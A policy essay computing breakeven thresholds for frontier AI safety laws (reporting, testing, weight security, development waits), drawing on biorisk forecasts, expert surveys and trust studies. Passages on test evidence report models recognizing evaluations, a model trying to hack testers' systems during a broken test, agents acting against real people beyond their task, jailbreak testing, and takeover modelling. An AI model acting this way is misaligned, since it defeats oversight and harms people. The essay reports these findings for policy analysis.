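A testing rule at $200 million a year has to remove 2 percent of a 0.1 percent risk of a million deaths, or 20 percent of the same risk of a $1 trillion loss. For testing to prevent a catastrophe, the model that would have caused it has to be one that the rule covers, the tests have to reveal the danger, somebody has to act on the result, and the fix has to work. As an example, suppose that the rule covers the model 80 percent of the time and that each of the other steps works half the time:

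0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 percent

That is five times the threshold for a million deaths and only half the threshold for the $1 trillion loss.

A rule can reduce only the risk that comes from the developers it covers. SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Industry groups that opposed it pointed out that small companies can also build powerful models, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If half of the risk came from developers outside the law, even a perfect testing rule could remove only half of the risk. The groups wanted the law to focus on the danger of the model instead of the size of the company, and the arithmetic supports them on this point. However, covering more developers would also cost more.

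Most current laws let the developer decide whether to release a model, and billions of dollars of its revenue may depend on the release. A power to block models should make action more likely when a test finds something serious. In the example, raising the probability of action from 50 to 80 percent would raise the share of risk removed from 10 to 16 percent. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the blocking power in Amodei's outline but expects the decisions to be contested because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

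The same power could also delay releases, which can make a testing rule very expensive. At the $1.4 billion a day from the earlier illustration, one day of delay would raise the rule's cost from $200 million to about $1.6 billion. The rule would then have to remove 16 percent of the risk of a million deaths instead of 2 percent, and at a 0.1 percent baseline, even eliminating the risk of a $1 trillion loss would no longer justify it.

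### Security: only some of the risk involves theft

To break even, a $2 billion security rule has to lower the yearly probability of a catastrophe that kills a million people by 0.02 percentage points, which is a fifth of a 0.1 percent baseline. It can do this only by preventing catastrophes that begin with stolen model weights. Better security for the weights would do little to stop a model from escaping its developer's control or a paying customer from misusing it. If theft accounts for a fifth of the risk, the rule breaks even only if it stops every theft that would have led to catastrophe.

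A more generous example gives theft 40 percent of the risk. Suppose that the new defenses stop 60 percent of the thieves who would otherwise succeed, and that half of those they stop cannot get an equally dangerous model somewhere else. Then:

0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12 percent

The rule fails at a baseline risk of 0.1 percent a year and passes easily at 1 percent, where it needs to reduce the risk by only 2 percent. The last factor is the hardest to defend. If a free model with published weights is only a few months behind the stolen one, the thief can wait for it, and the rule only delays the catastrophe.

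Companies can also buy security in stages, and each stage should have its own test. Protecting five companies against ordinary hackers costs about $50 million a year, so it has to remove 0.5 percent of the same risk of a million deaths. Expanding that protection to a $2 billion program has to remove another 19.5 percent. The stronger program might look acceptable only because it includes the cheap measures, which provide much of the risk reduction. Basic security could quite possibly pass by a wide margin while the extra spending fails. The reverse is also possible, if the only thieves who could cause a catastrophe are intelligence agencies that basic security would never stop.

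### The wait: what a few months are worth

Unlike the other rules, a wait is meant to buy time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. This makes people safer only if companies keep their strongest model out of capabilities research, researchers use the extra months to find better safeguards, and developers adopt those safeguards. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's 14-day version in full. That version bars the new model only from research aimed at improving the capabilities of later models, so Anthropic can use it for safety research from the first day.

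Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, and Lifland calls both figures highly uncertain. A 14-day wait throughout the same period would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

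The yearly formula fits this poorly. The benefit comes once, when AI becomes able to do most research by itself, and the costs come every time a company has to wait. Suppose that the rule lasts for three years, with one wait a year, and costs $300 billion in total. If the danger is that everyone in the country dies, the wait has to lower the one-time probability of this by:

$300 billion / $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 0.009 percentage points

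This reduction is about 0.9 percent of a one-time risk of 1 percent, or 0.09 percent of a risk of 10 percent. Whether a four-month wait could achieve it depends on how much safety work remains. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. If it took ten years, for illustration, and each month of work removed an equal part of the risk, four months would remove about 3 percent of the risk. The wait would then be worthwhile if the one-time risk were above roughly 0.3 percent.

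Häggström calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, and Lifland would like the 60 to 90 days to be longer. Even if they are right, the wait could still pass a breakeven test. A measure that removes 3 percent of the risk can be worth its cost, although the remaining 97 percent is a good reason to want something stronger. Amodei sees the proposed period as a starting point that a government agency could extend, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could grow over time.

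The case is much weaker for smaller catastrophes. If the worst outcome is a million deaths, the three waits have to lower the one-time probability by 3 percentage points to break even, so the risk must be at least that large to begin with. If four months of waiting removes 3 percent of the risk, the benefits could never exceed the cost. At the low end of the cost range, $1 billion per wait instead of $100 billion, the three waits need to lower the probability by only 0.03 percentage points. With the same 3 percent reduction, they break even if the one-time risk of a million deaths is about 1 percent.

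A delay is also less certain than the other rules to reduce the risk rather than raise it. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland, who favors a pause, thinks the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown safety requires, and so wants an international agreement. A wait of a few months could raise the risk if it put a less careful developer in front. If it did, the rule would not be justified, however large the loss it was meant to prevent.

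### Testing a law part by part

Most AI laws combine several duties, and a package can pass a breakeven test even if one part wastes money. SB 53 is a useful example because the legislature's analysis lists the state's costs for each part separately. Besides the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, the law protects whistleblowers, has the Department of Technology review the law's definitions for perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The planning would cost about $2.5 million, and the analysis lists the cost of running the cluster only as unknown but potentially significant.

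Suppose publishing and reporting cost $10 million a year and remove 6 percent of the risk, as in the example where each of four steps works half the time. Suppose also the cluster costs $50 million a year to run, and safety research on it removes another 1 percent. These figures are invented. With a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, removing 1 percent of the risk is worth $10 million a year.

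| Part | Yearly cost | Share it must remove | Share it removes | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing and reporting | $10 million | 1% | 6% | $50 million |
| Computing cluster | $50 million | 5% | 1% | −$40 million |
| Both together | $60 million | 6% | 7% | $10 million |

The package passes, but dropping the CalCompute cluster would make it five times as valuable. A legislator who read only the bottom row would miss this. CalCompute's supporters also want it for research unrelated to catastrophes, and $40 million a year in benefits from that research would be enough for it to break even.

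Some parts of a law are worth more together than alone, so the best way to value one part is to estimate how much less the law would reduce the risk without it. For example, a company is less likely to hide an incident if whistleblower protection lets its engineers safely tell the attorney general about it. If reporting removed 6 percent of the risk with the protection and 5 percent without it, the protection would be worth $10 million a year, probably far more than it costs the state. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible, and the legislature's analysis confirms that contractors lost their coverage. Even a protection that costs very little can fail if it doesn't cover the people most likely to see the danger. Adding up the values of the parts can also count the same reduction twice,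 and this problem is worse when several laws are credited with it.

Analysts can use the same method on a single amendment. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement. Suppose audits would have made companies report the warning signs 75 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. With the other three steps still at one half, the share of the risk removed rises from about 6.3 to 9.4 percent. At $10 million for each percentage point, the audits are worth about $31 million a year, or roughly $2 million for each of fifteen companies. If a company's yearly audit costs less than that, removing the requirement gave up more in safety benefits than it saved.

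## Is there evidence that the rules reduce risk by that much?

The examples in the last section assumed that most steps in a rule work about half the time, but nobody has measured whether real rules do that well. The laws are too new, and catastrophes too rare, to compare how often disasters happen with and without them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers count modeling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. By that standard, expert forecasts, economic models and tests of AI systems provide some evidence. Almost all of it is about safeguards, though, and only the safeguards that companies would not have adopted anyway count as a benefit of the law.

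### Forecasts of epidemics

The most detailed forecasts concern human-caused epidemics. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that chance would change if AI models reached certain abilities, and if companies and governments responded with certain safeguards. The table shows the experts' median answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

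| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last row, AI developers keep their model weights private and make their models resist jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safety rules. The law also requires companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, or about two-thirds. But the screening requirement doesn't apply to AI developers, and the institute's summary gives only the combined figure, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from the developers' measures.

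At $10 million per death, 100,000 deaths amount to a $1 trillion loss. For a loss of that size, the thresholds are 0.001 percentage points a year for reporting, 0.02 for testing and 0.2 for security. To compare these with the forecast, an analyst also needs to know how much of the 0.85 points comes from the AI safeguards and how much of those safeguards exists only because of the law. The table shows the reduction, in percentage points, that an analyst could attribute to a law under various guesses about these two shares.

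| Part due to AI safeguards | Law adds 1% of them | Law adds 10% | Law adds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0009 | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

A $10 million reporting rule breaks even almost everywhere in this table. A $200 million testing rule breaks even in five of the nine cells, and a $2 billion security rule only in the bottom right corner. AI safeguards and DNA screening may also overlap. If screening alone would stop most attackers, AI safeguards add little once screening is in place.

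Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached similar numbers by breaking the risk into steps. The calculation starts with the number of people who have relevant training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many the authorities would miss, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. If AI enabled another 10 percent of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. The median estimate from eleven reviewers was a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The agreement with the larger survey is weaker evidence than it appears, because Righetti also co-wrote that survey and used forecasting data in this study.

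Righetti's increase amounts to about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, valued at roughly $100 billion. A testing rule would have to prevent 0.2 percent of that added harm to break even. If we count only American deaths and assume that the virus spreads evenly through the world's population, the rule would have to prevent about 5 percent. Righetti's central estimate for a single epidemic is 2.5 million deaths. With the same even spread, about 100,000 of them would be American, so $1 trillion is a reasonable loss to use even under the White House guidance that focuses on US residents.

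### A trial that lowered the estimates

The experts in the 2025 survey mostly expected AI to match the top virologists after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, this result means the yearly risk had already risen to 1.5 percent. But a model that answers written questions well may not help a beginner in a laboratory, and a later experiment tested whether it does.

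Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One could use only the internet, while the other could also use AI models available in summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2 percent of the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

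Most of the 77 forecasters expected AI to help a good deal. Their median forecasts were 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. The virologists were furthest off, at 40 percent with AI and 30 percent without, although the subgroups were small. This is a reason to be careful with the earlier survey, because knowing biology may have been of little use to the experts in predicting how much AI would help beginners.

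After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That figure includes outbreaks unrelated to AI. To break even on this danger alone, a testing rule would have to remove a tenth of that risk, and a $2 billion security rule would have to remove all of it. The forecasters also disagreed widely in the first survey. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and on that estimate a testing rule would not break even if it eliminated the risk entirely.

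The trial shows what models could do in mid-2025, and later models are much more capable. The forecasters said they would put the yearly risk at 0.7 percent if a new trial found a success rate of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without, and at 1.3 percent if the success rate with AI were 50 percent. In the first case, AI adds about 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk, and a testing rule has to remove a twentieth of that to pass. We would therefore learn more about whether testing rules pass by repeating the trial with current models than by running another survey.

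### What experts think of the rules

Two other expert panels considered policies more directly. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study for RAND, in which experts give their opinions, see the others' and then answer again. Twenty-four US experts rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds in early 2025. They had little confidence in most of the measures and became more skeptical about feasibility over the rounds. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks highest, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest.

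This looks bad for testing and security rules, which are mandatory standards, and somewhat better for reporting. But the experts rated whether each measure was desirable and feasible, and neither rating converts into a share of risk removed. A measure can seem infeasible because Congress will not pass it, but it can still work well if a state passes it. California and New York both enacted their laws after the panel finished.

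In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a larger panel of 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would do catastrophic harm over five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organizations carried on as usual, the average estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of the risks. With "pragmatic mitigations," it stayed above 10 percent for only five.

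One of those five was the danger from AI models with capabilities such as deception, cyberattack and weapons design. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from such models over five years at 21.5 percent without new measures and more than 10 percent with them, so the measures would remove at most a little over half of the risk. Spread evenly over the five years, the 21.5 percent chance is about 4.7 percent a year. If the loss is $100 billion, a testing rule has to remove about 4 percent of the risk to break even, and a security rule about 42 percent. If the loss is a million deaths, valued at $10 trillion, both shares are a hundred times smaller.

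That hundredfold gap comes from the survey's own definition, which treats a million deaths and $100 billion as equally catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues warn that these anchors may not be equivalent and that the averages summarize what experts believe, not how often such events happen. The mitigation scenario was also general, so the survey cannot show how much of the improvement a particular law would produce. Still, the results suggest that many experts think ordinary precautions could remove a much larger share of the risk than a testing rule would need to remove to break even.

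### A model of companies racing each other

The epidemic forecasts leave out the danger that AI systems escape human control. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this danger for three companies racing from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At any moment the danger is:

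(danger of the current model + danger from the speed of progress) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows over time. A year of safety research at the starting rate cuts the later danger by about 64%. A slower company therefore reaches each level of capability with more knowledge, but also spends longer at that level. The company that finishes first is more likely to win a commercial prize, while a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three companies. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the risk.

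Gan's main inputs are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which supposes that the race would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. In that scenario, the chance would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. The project said that it was highly uncertain and gave these numbers "for the sake of example". The next table shows the results of Gan's model with these inputs.

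| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Every company raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing | 53.6% |
| One company cuts capability research almost to zero, the others respond freely | 57% |
| A common limit on capability research, with at most 12 months of delay | 47% |
| A common limit with no deadline | 6% |

All of these reductions are far larger than the thresholds, but they are nearly circular as evidence because Gan used the project's 40 percent figure to decide how quickly safety research reduces the danger. If safety research taught companies nothing, slowing down would increase the risk in the model, since companies would spend more time with dangerous systems. We can't use the model to determine which assumption about safety research is closer to the truth. Gan also tried a lower starting risk of 25 percent, which a common limit reduced to 3.8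 percent.

The model is more useful for showing how companies might undo part of a rule's benefit. Gan made safety research 25 percent more productive in the model, which would have cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if companies had kept developing AI at the same speed. But they responded to the lower danger by racing faster, and the risk fell only to 66 percent. Across several versions of this experiment, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the reduction. With a similar loss, the testing rule in the last section's example would remove about 7 percent of the risk instead of 10 percent.

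Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal safety controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. But it still affects the breakeven calculation, because if the companies keep their promises, a law requiring similar audits adds less than it would have a year earlier. The law would mostly add enforcement, and it would bind companies that did not sign.

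### How long a security rule keeps working

The forecasts and the racing model provide little evidence about theft. In the security example, thieves who failed to steal a model could find an equally dangerous one elsewhere half the time. That fraction probably rises over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, models how a capability spreads after one developer demonstrates it. Hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so each year more people can afford to reproduce the capability without stealing anything. Controls can therefore become less effective even if the policy doesn't change.

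A simple calculation shows how long the protection might last. If a capability first costs K to reproduce, the cost falls by a factor of f each year, and a dangerous group has a budget of b, the group can afford it after:

T = ln(K / b) / ln(f) years

In a hypothetical example, a capability costs $1 billion at first, and the cost falls by 90% each year. A group with $10 million could afford it after two years. If the cost fell by 75% a year instead, the group would wait 3.3 years. A group with $100 million would wait half as long in either case. The length of the wait depends as much on how fast the cost falls as on the group's budget.

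Whether a delay of T years prevents a catastrophe or only postpones it depends on how soon the rest of society can defend itself. If defenses will be ready D years after the capability first appears, and the danger is the same each year until then, keeping the model from thieves for T years removes T/D of the danger from them. With two years of protection and defenses that take five years, that is 40 percent. In the earlier example, where theft accounted for 40 percent of all risk and the rule stopped 60 percent of thieves, the share removed becomes:

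0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 9.6 percent

This is a little less than the 12 percent in the original example. If defenses took only two years to build, the rule would remove 24 percent of the risk, enough to justify a $2 billion program if the yearly chance of a million deaths is 0.1 percent. Sytsma therefore recommends using the time to build defenses, especially controls on the materials and equipment needed to turn an AI capability into a weapon, because those materials and equipment may stay scarce after the models have spread.

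Developers have some experience with defenses of this kind. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, researchers showed that AI tools could redesign proteins so that software for screening DNA orders would miss them. Developers then patched the software. But not every problem will be fixed so quickly. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that assessing the biological risk of a model's behavior may take weeks or months, much longer than it often takes to fix a flaw in ordinary software.

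### What testing has found and changed

Testing before release has found dangers, and developers have sometimes responded. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* describes how OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry in August 2025 and released it with added safeguards. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said around then that their models were close to helping novices build biological weapons. A testing rule depends on developers finding dangers and then adding safeguards, but no American law required OpenAI to do so.

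Safeguards have also become harder to break in outside tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute looks for general-purpose, or "universal", jailbreaks. Its testers needed minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is about 40 times longer, but the testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tried. Someone prepared to spend months making a pathogen is unlikely to give up after several hours. The improvement probably helps more by deterring casual misuse or by giving a company time to notice the attempts and close the account.

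A government also needs enough staff to test every important model. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years. That pace would be enough for the ten models a year assumed in the low estimate of testing costs, but not for the 60 in the high estimate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem about a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the proposal, the center could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. An understaffed center would therefore find fewer dangers in time, even with good tests.

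### When the tests mislead or cause harm

A test result is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI models were weakening. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested. A model that does so may behave well for testers and differently for customers, and the developer may then release it with more confidence than if nobody had tested it.

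Models also cheat on tests. The AI Security Institute describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible, during which a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testers' own systems. The institute considers its count of cheating attempts a lower bound, because its monitor may miss some. In the earlier example, tests revealed the danger half the time. If models fooled half of the tests that would have revealed it, the rule would remove 5 percent of the risk instead of 10 percent. That is still above the 2 percent needed to break even on a catastrophe that would kill a million people and has a baseline risk of 0.1 percent a year.

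Testing can also cause damage. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began in a test. In August 2026 the UK institute reported an incident of its own, one of several across the sector, in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and then resumed most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If the tests that a law required did $100 million of damage a year, they would raise both the cost and the threshold of a $200 million testing rule by half. But these incidents also revealed how models behave when they reach real targets, and it was better for testers to learn this than for customers to.

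### Dangerous models that the rules miss

A threshold of 10^26 training operations was a reasonable stand-in for the next generation of powerful models when legislators began using it, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* how that connection weakened. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved by using more computing power to answer each question, and o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding. They conclude that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold.

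Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass any threshold set in 2025. But they warn that the number of training operations will become a poorer guide to danger if developers rely more on other ways of improving models, or if AI systems discover designs that take less computing to train. Companies may test models below the threshold anyway, but a mandate is supposed to matter most when a company would prefer not to test.

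In the testing example, the rule covered the dangerous model 80 percent of the time and removed 10 percent of the risk. If it covered the model only 20 percent of the time, it would remove 2.5 percent, which is barely enough to break even for a million deaths at a 0.1 percent baseline risk. Lowering the threshold to the European level of 10^25 operations would help for a while, but it would also cover more models that pose little danger. It would also leave open how to count operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a training run that failed. A company near the threshold could choose whichever count keeps its model below it.

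They would prefer to select companies by how much those companies spend on AI research or computing, and to regulate everything the selected companies do at the frontier. That would cover powerful models that took little computing to train, but it would still miss specialized biological models, many of which come from universities. Fewer than 1.5 percent of the more than 1,100 such models in a review cited in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* had any safeguards against misuse. A rule for large AI companies would not reduce the epidemic risk from these tools.

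### How the evidence compares with the thresholds

No mandatory report is documented to have prevented a serious AI incident, and California will publish its first summaries only in 2027. Experience with similar laws is discouraging. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. But a reporting rule needs to lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by only 0.001 percentage points. That is about 1/850 of the reduction experts expected from safeguards against engineered epidemics, or 0.5 percent of the whole epidemic risk on the forecasters' lower estimate after the laboratory trial. The rule probably meets this threshold if officials can act on the reports, even without counting what they might learn for later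 decisions.

The evidence for testing is better, but mixed. Companies have found dangerous capabilities and added safeguards, and experts think that safeguards can remove much of the risk. To break even against a $1 trillion loss, a testing rule must reduce the risk by 0.02 percentage points, about one-fortieth of the reduction in the epidemic survey. It could plausibly do so if AI now gives novices substantial help in the laboratory and the law covers the models that provide it. If AI helps novices no more than it did in the 2025 trial, epidemics alone do not justify the rule, and the case for it depends on the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control. The threshold of 10^26 operations is the easiest weakness for legislators to fix.

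Security has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has published a forecast of how often thieves will steal frontier models, or how many of those thefts would end in catastrophe. A $2 billion program would have to reduce risk by 0.2 percentage points to break even. That is nearly a quarter of the effect that the experts expected from all the safeguards together, and equal to the entire epidemic risk in the later estimate. The program breaks even easily only for someone who believes that losses in the trillions have a yearly risk of several percent, as some of the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues might. Basic protection against ordinary hackers costs $50 million a year and would have to reduce risk by only 0.005 points, which makes it much easier to justify. This protection would also keep thieves from stealing models and removing the safeguards that companies add as a result of testing.

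## How should gains in public trust be counted?

Supporters of frontier AI rules claim benefits besides preventing catastrophes. California's legislature cited public trust as a reason for SB 53, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists it as a benefit of transparency but doesn't estimate its size. Counting this benefit could determine whether a testing rule meets its breakeven threshold, because the rule narrowly meets or misses it under many plausible assumptions.

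The word "trust" covers several benefits. People may use AI more because they feel safe. The public may react less harshly to an accident, so a useful technology survives it. People may also worry less, which is worth something to them even if they never use AI.

Increased use is the easiest of these gains to measure. Researchers could tell a random half of a product's users about a rule and compare how much each half uses the product. Comparing states would work less well, because Texans use the same models as Californians and get the same protection from California's law. Analysts can observe a smaller backlash only after an accident, so for now they have to rely on the history of other technologies. Peace of mind does not show up in sales figures, so economists would have to ask people what they would pay for it.

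### Do rules make people use AI more?

Polls suggest that most people want rules for AI. In a September poll of 2,140 Americans, reported in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping it under human control. In a British survey reported by DIGIT, 72 percent said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2022/23.

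People who want AI regulated may use it even without regulation. Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It* describes a survey in which both regular users and novices supported more regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This is good evidence about which rules people would choose, but it does not show whether they would trust or use AI more once those rules were in place.

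Experiments that vary what people are told about the rules come closer to an answer, but their results conflict. The most favorable result comes from *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, which tested how different facts about a medical AI device affected people's willingness to use it. Learning that the device had regulatory approval raised the odds that people would use it by 73 percent. If half would have used it without that information, learning of the approval would raise the share to about 63 percent. It also made people less likely to have doubts or want a second opinion.

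However, a regulator approves a medical device after reviewing evidence about that device. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for approval of individual models, and a developer cannot truthfully tell customers that California has approved its model. The result is therefore more relevant to a licensing system, such as one based on the power to block models in Amodei's outline, than to a duty to publish reports.

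In *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) tested a different change in the rules and found that the choice of regulator made no detectable difference to trust or support. They showed 1,008 Americans descriptions of AI in cars, surgery, drones, policing and social media, and randomly varied whether government agencies, private industry or users regulated it. Raising the AI's stated accuracy from 85 to 99 percent, by contrast, increased trust by almost 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Every description included some kind of regulator, so the experiment could not show what happens when there is none.

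For businesses, regulation may reduce AI adoption. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, told more than a thousand US managers about actual or proposed rules. The managers then gave more weight to safety but planned to adopt less AI. An earlier version, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), estimated that telling managers about a general law requiring large firms to assess their own AI systems reduced the number of business processes in which they would use AI by about 16 percent. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* reports that the effect was stronger in smaller firms. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar later co-led the California report that names trust as a benefit of transparency.

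The managers were reading about duties that might fall on their own companies, so their answers reflect both any reassurance the rules gave them and the burden they expected. A frontier AI law puts its duties on the developer, and a manager who buys the developer's product might see them as free quality control. The experiment also measured intentions rather than behavior, and it predates ChatGPT. The experiment is a reason not to assume that regulation raises adoption, but it does not show that frontier rules would lower it.

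A rule can't directly reassure people who have never heard of it. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* also reports that 68 percent of Germans surveyed lacked confidence in their government's AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, and CBS News reported that two-thirds doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately.

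### A billion users who don't trust it much

Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, argues that Americans will be slower to take up valuable uses of AI because only 32 percent of them trust it. This is plausible, but people have adopted AI quickly without trusting it. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*.

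Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that Americans' use of AI rose while their trust in it did not. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent. The share who thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time stayed at about 21 percent, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. Kreps and colleagues found a milder version of this in 2022, when people's support for using AI exceeded their trust in it in all five areas studied. Fear of missing out and a belief that later versions would be better helped explain the gap.

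Rules are clearly not necessary for people to start using AI, but they could still affect what people use it for. Quinnipiac asked whom people would want to read their medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. 3 percent would rely on the AI alone, while 81 percent wanted both the AI and a human. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may refuse to let it manage a pension, and a credible rule might change their mind about the pension. Any gain in adoption is therefore more likely to come from high-stakes uses than from new users, and counting weekly users would not capture it.

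### The comparison with nuclear power

The argument about backlash usually starts from nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, many countries built fewer reactors or closed existing ones, and so lost low-carbon electricity. On this view, one bad accident could set AI back in the same way, and modest rules now would protect against this at little cost. Lundgren and Tallberg also see a resemblance between AI and nuclear power, since opinions on nuclear regulation have shifted sharply with perceived risks and dramatic events.

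Accidents did turn people against nuclear power, but it is much less clear that regulation softens the reaction. The United States licensed and inspected its reactors long before the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities had also been canceling orders for years before the accident, because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly. Germany and France both regulated their reactors strictly, but after Fukushima Germany decided to close them all, while France kept most of them open. Much of the backlash also took the form of regulation, as new safety requirements made plants slower and more expensive to build.

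AI is also harder to abandon than nuclear power. A government can refuse to license a few dozen reactors, but hundreds of millions of people already use AI in their work. Data centers are the closest equivalent to reactors because they need local permission. In a Quinnipiac poll, Americans opposed having one in their community by 65 to 24 percent. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons, 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. Testing models for dangerous capabilities would not address any of these concerns.

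Still, the potential losses are large enough that a small effect would matter. Suppose that a serious accident has a 5 percent chance each year, and that a backlash would delay a new generation of models by a year, at a cost of $500 billion. A $200 million testing rule would pay for itself through this benefit alone if it lowered the chance of a backlash after an accident by:

$200 million / (0.05 × $500 billion) = 0.8 percentage points

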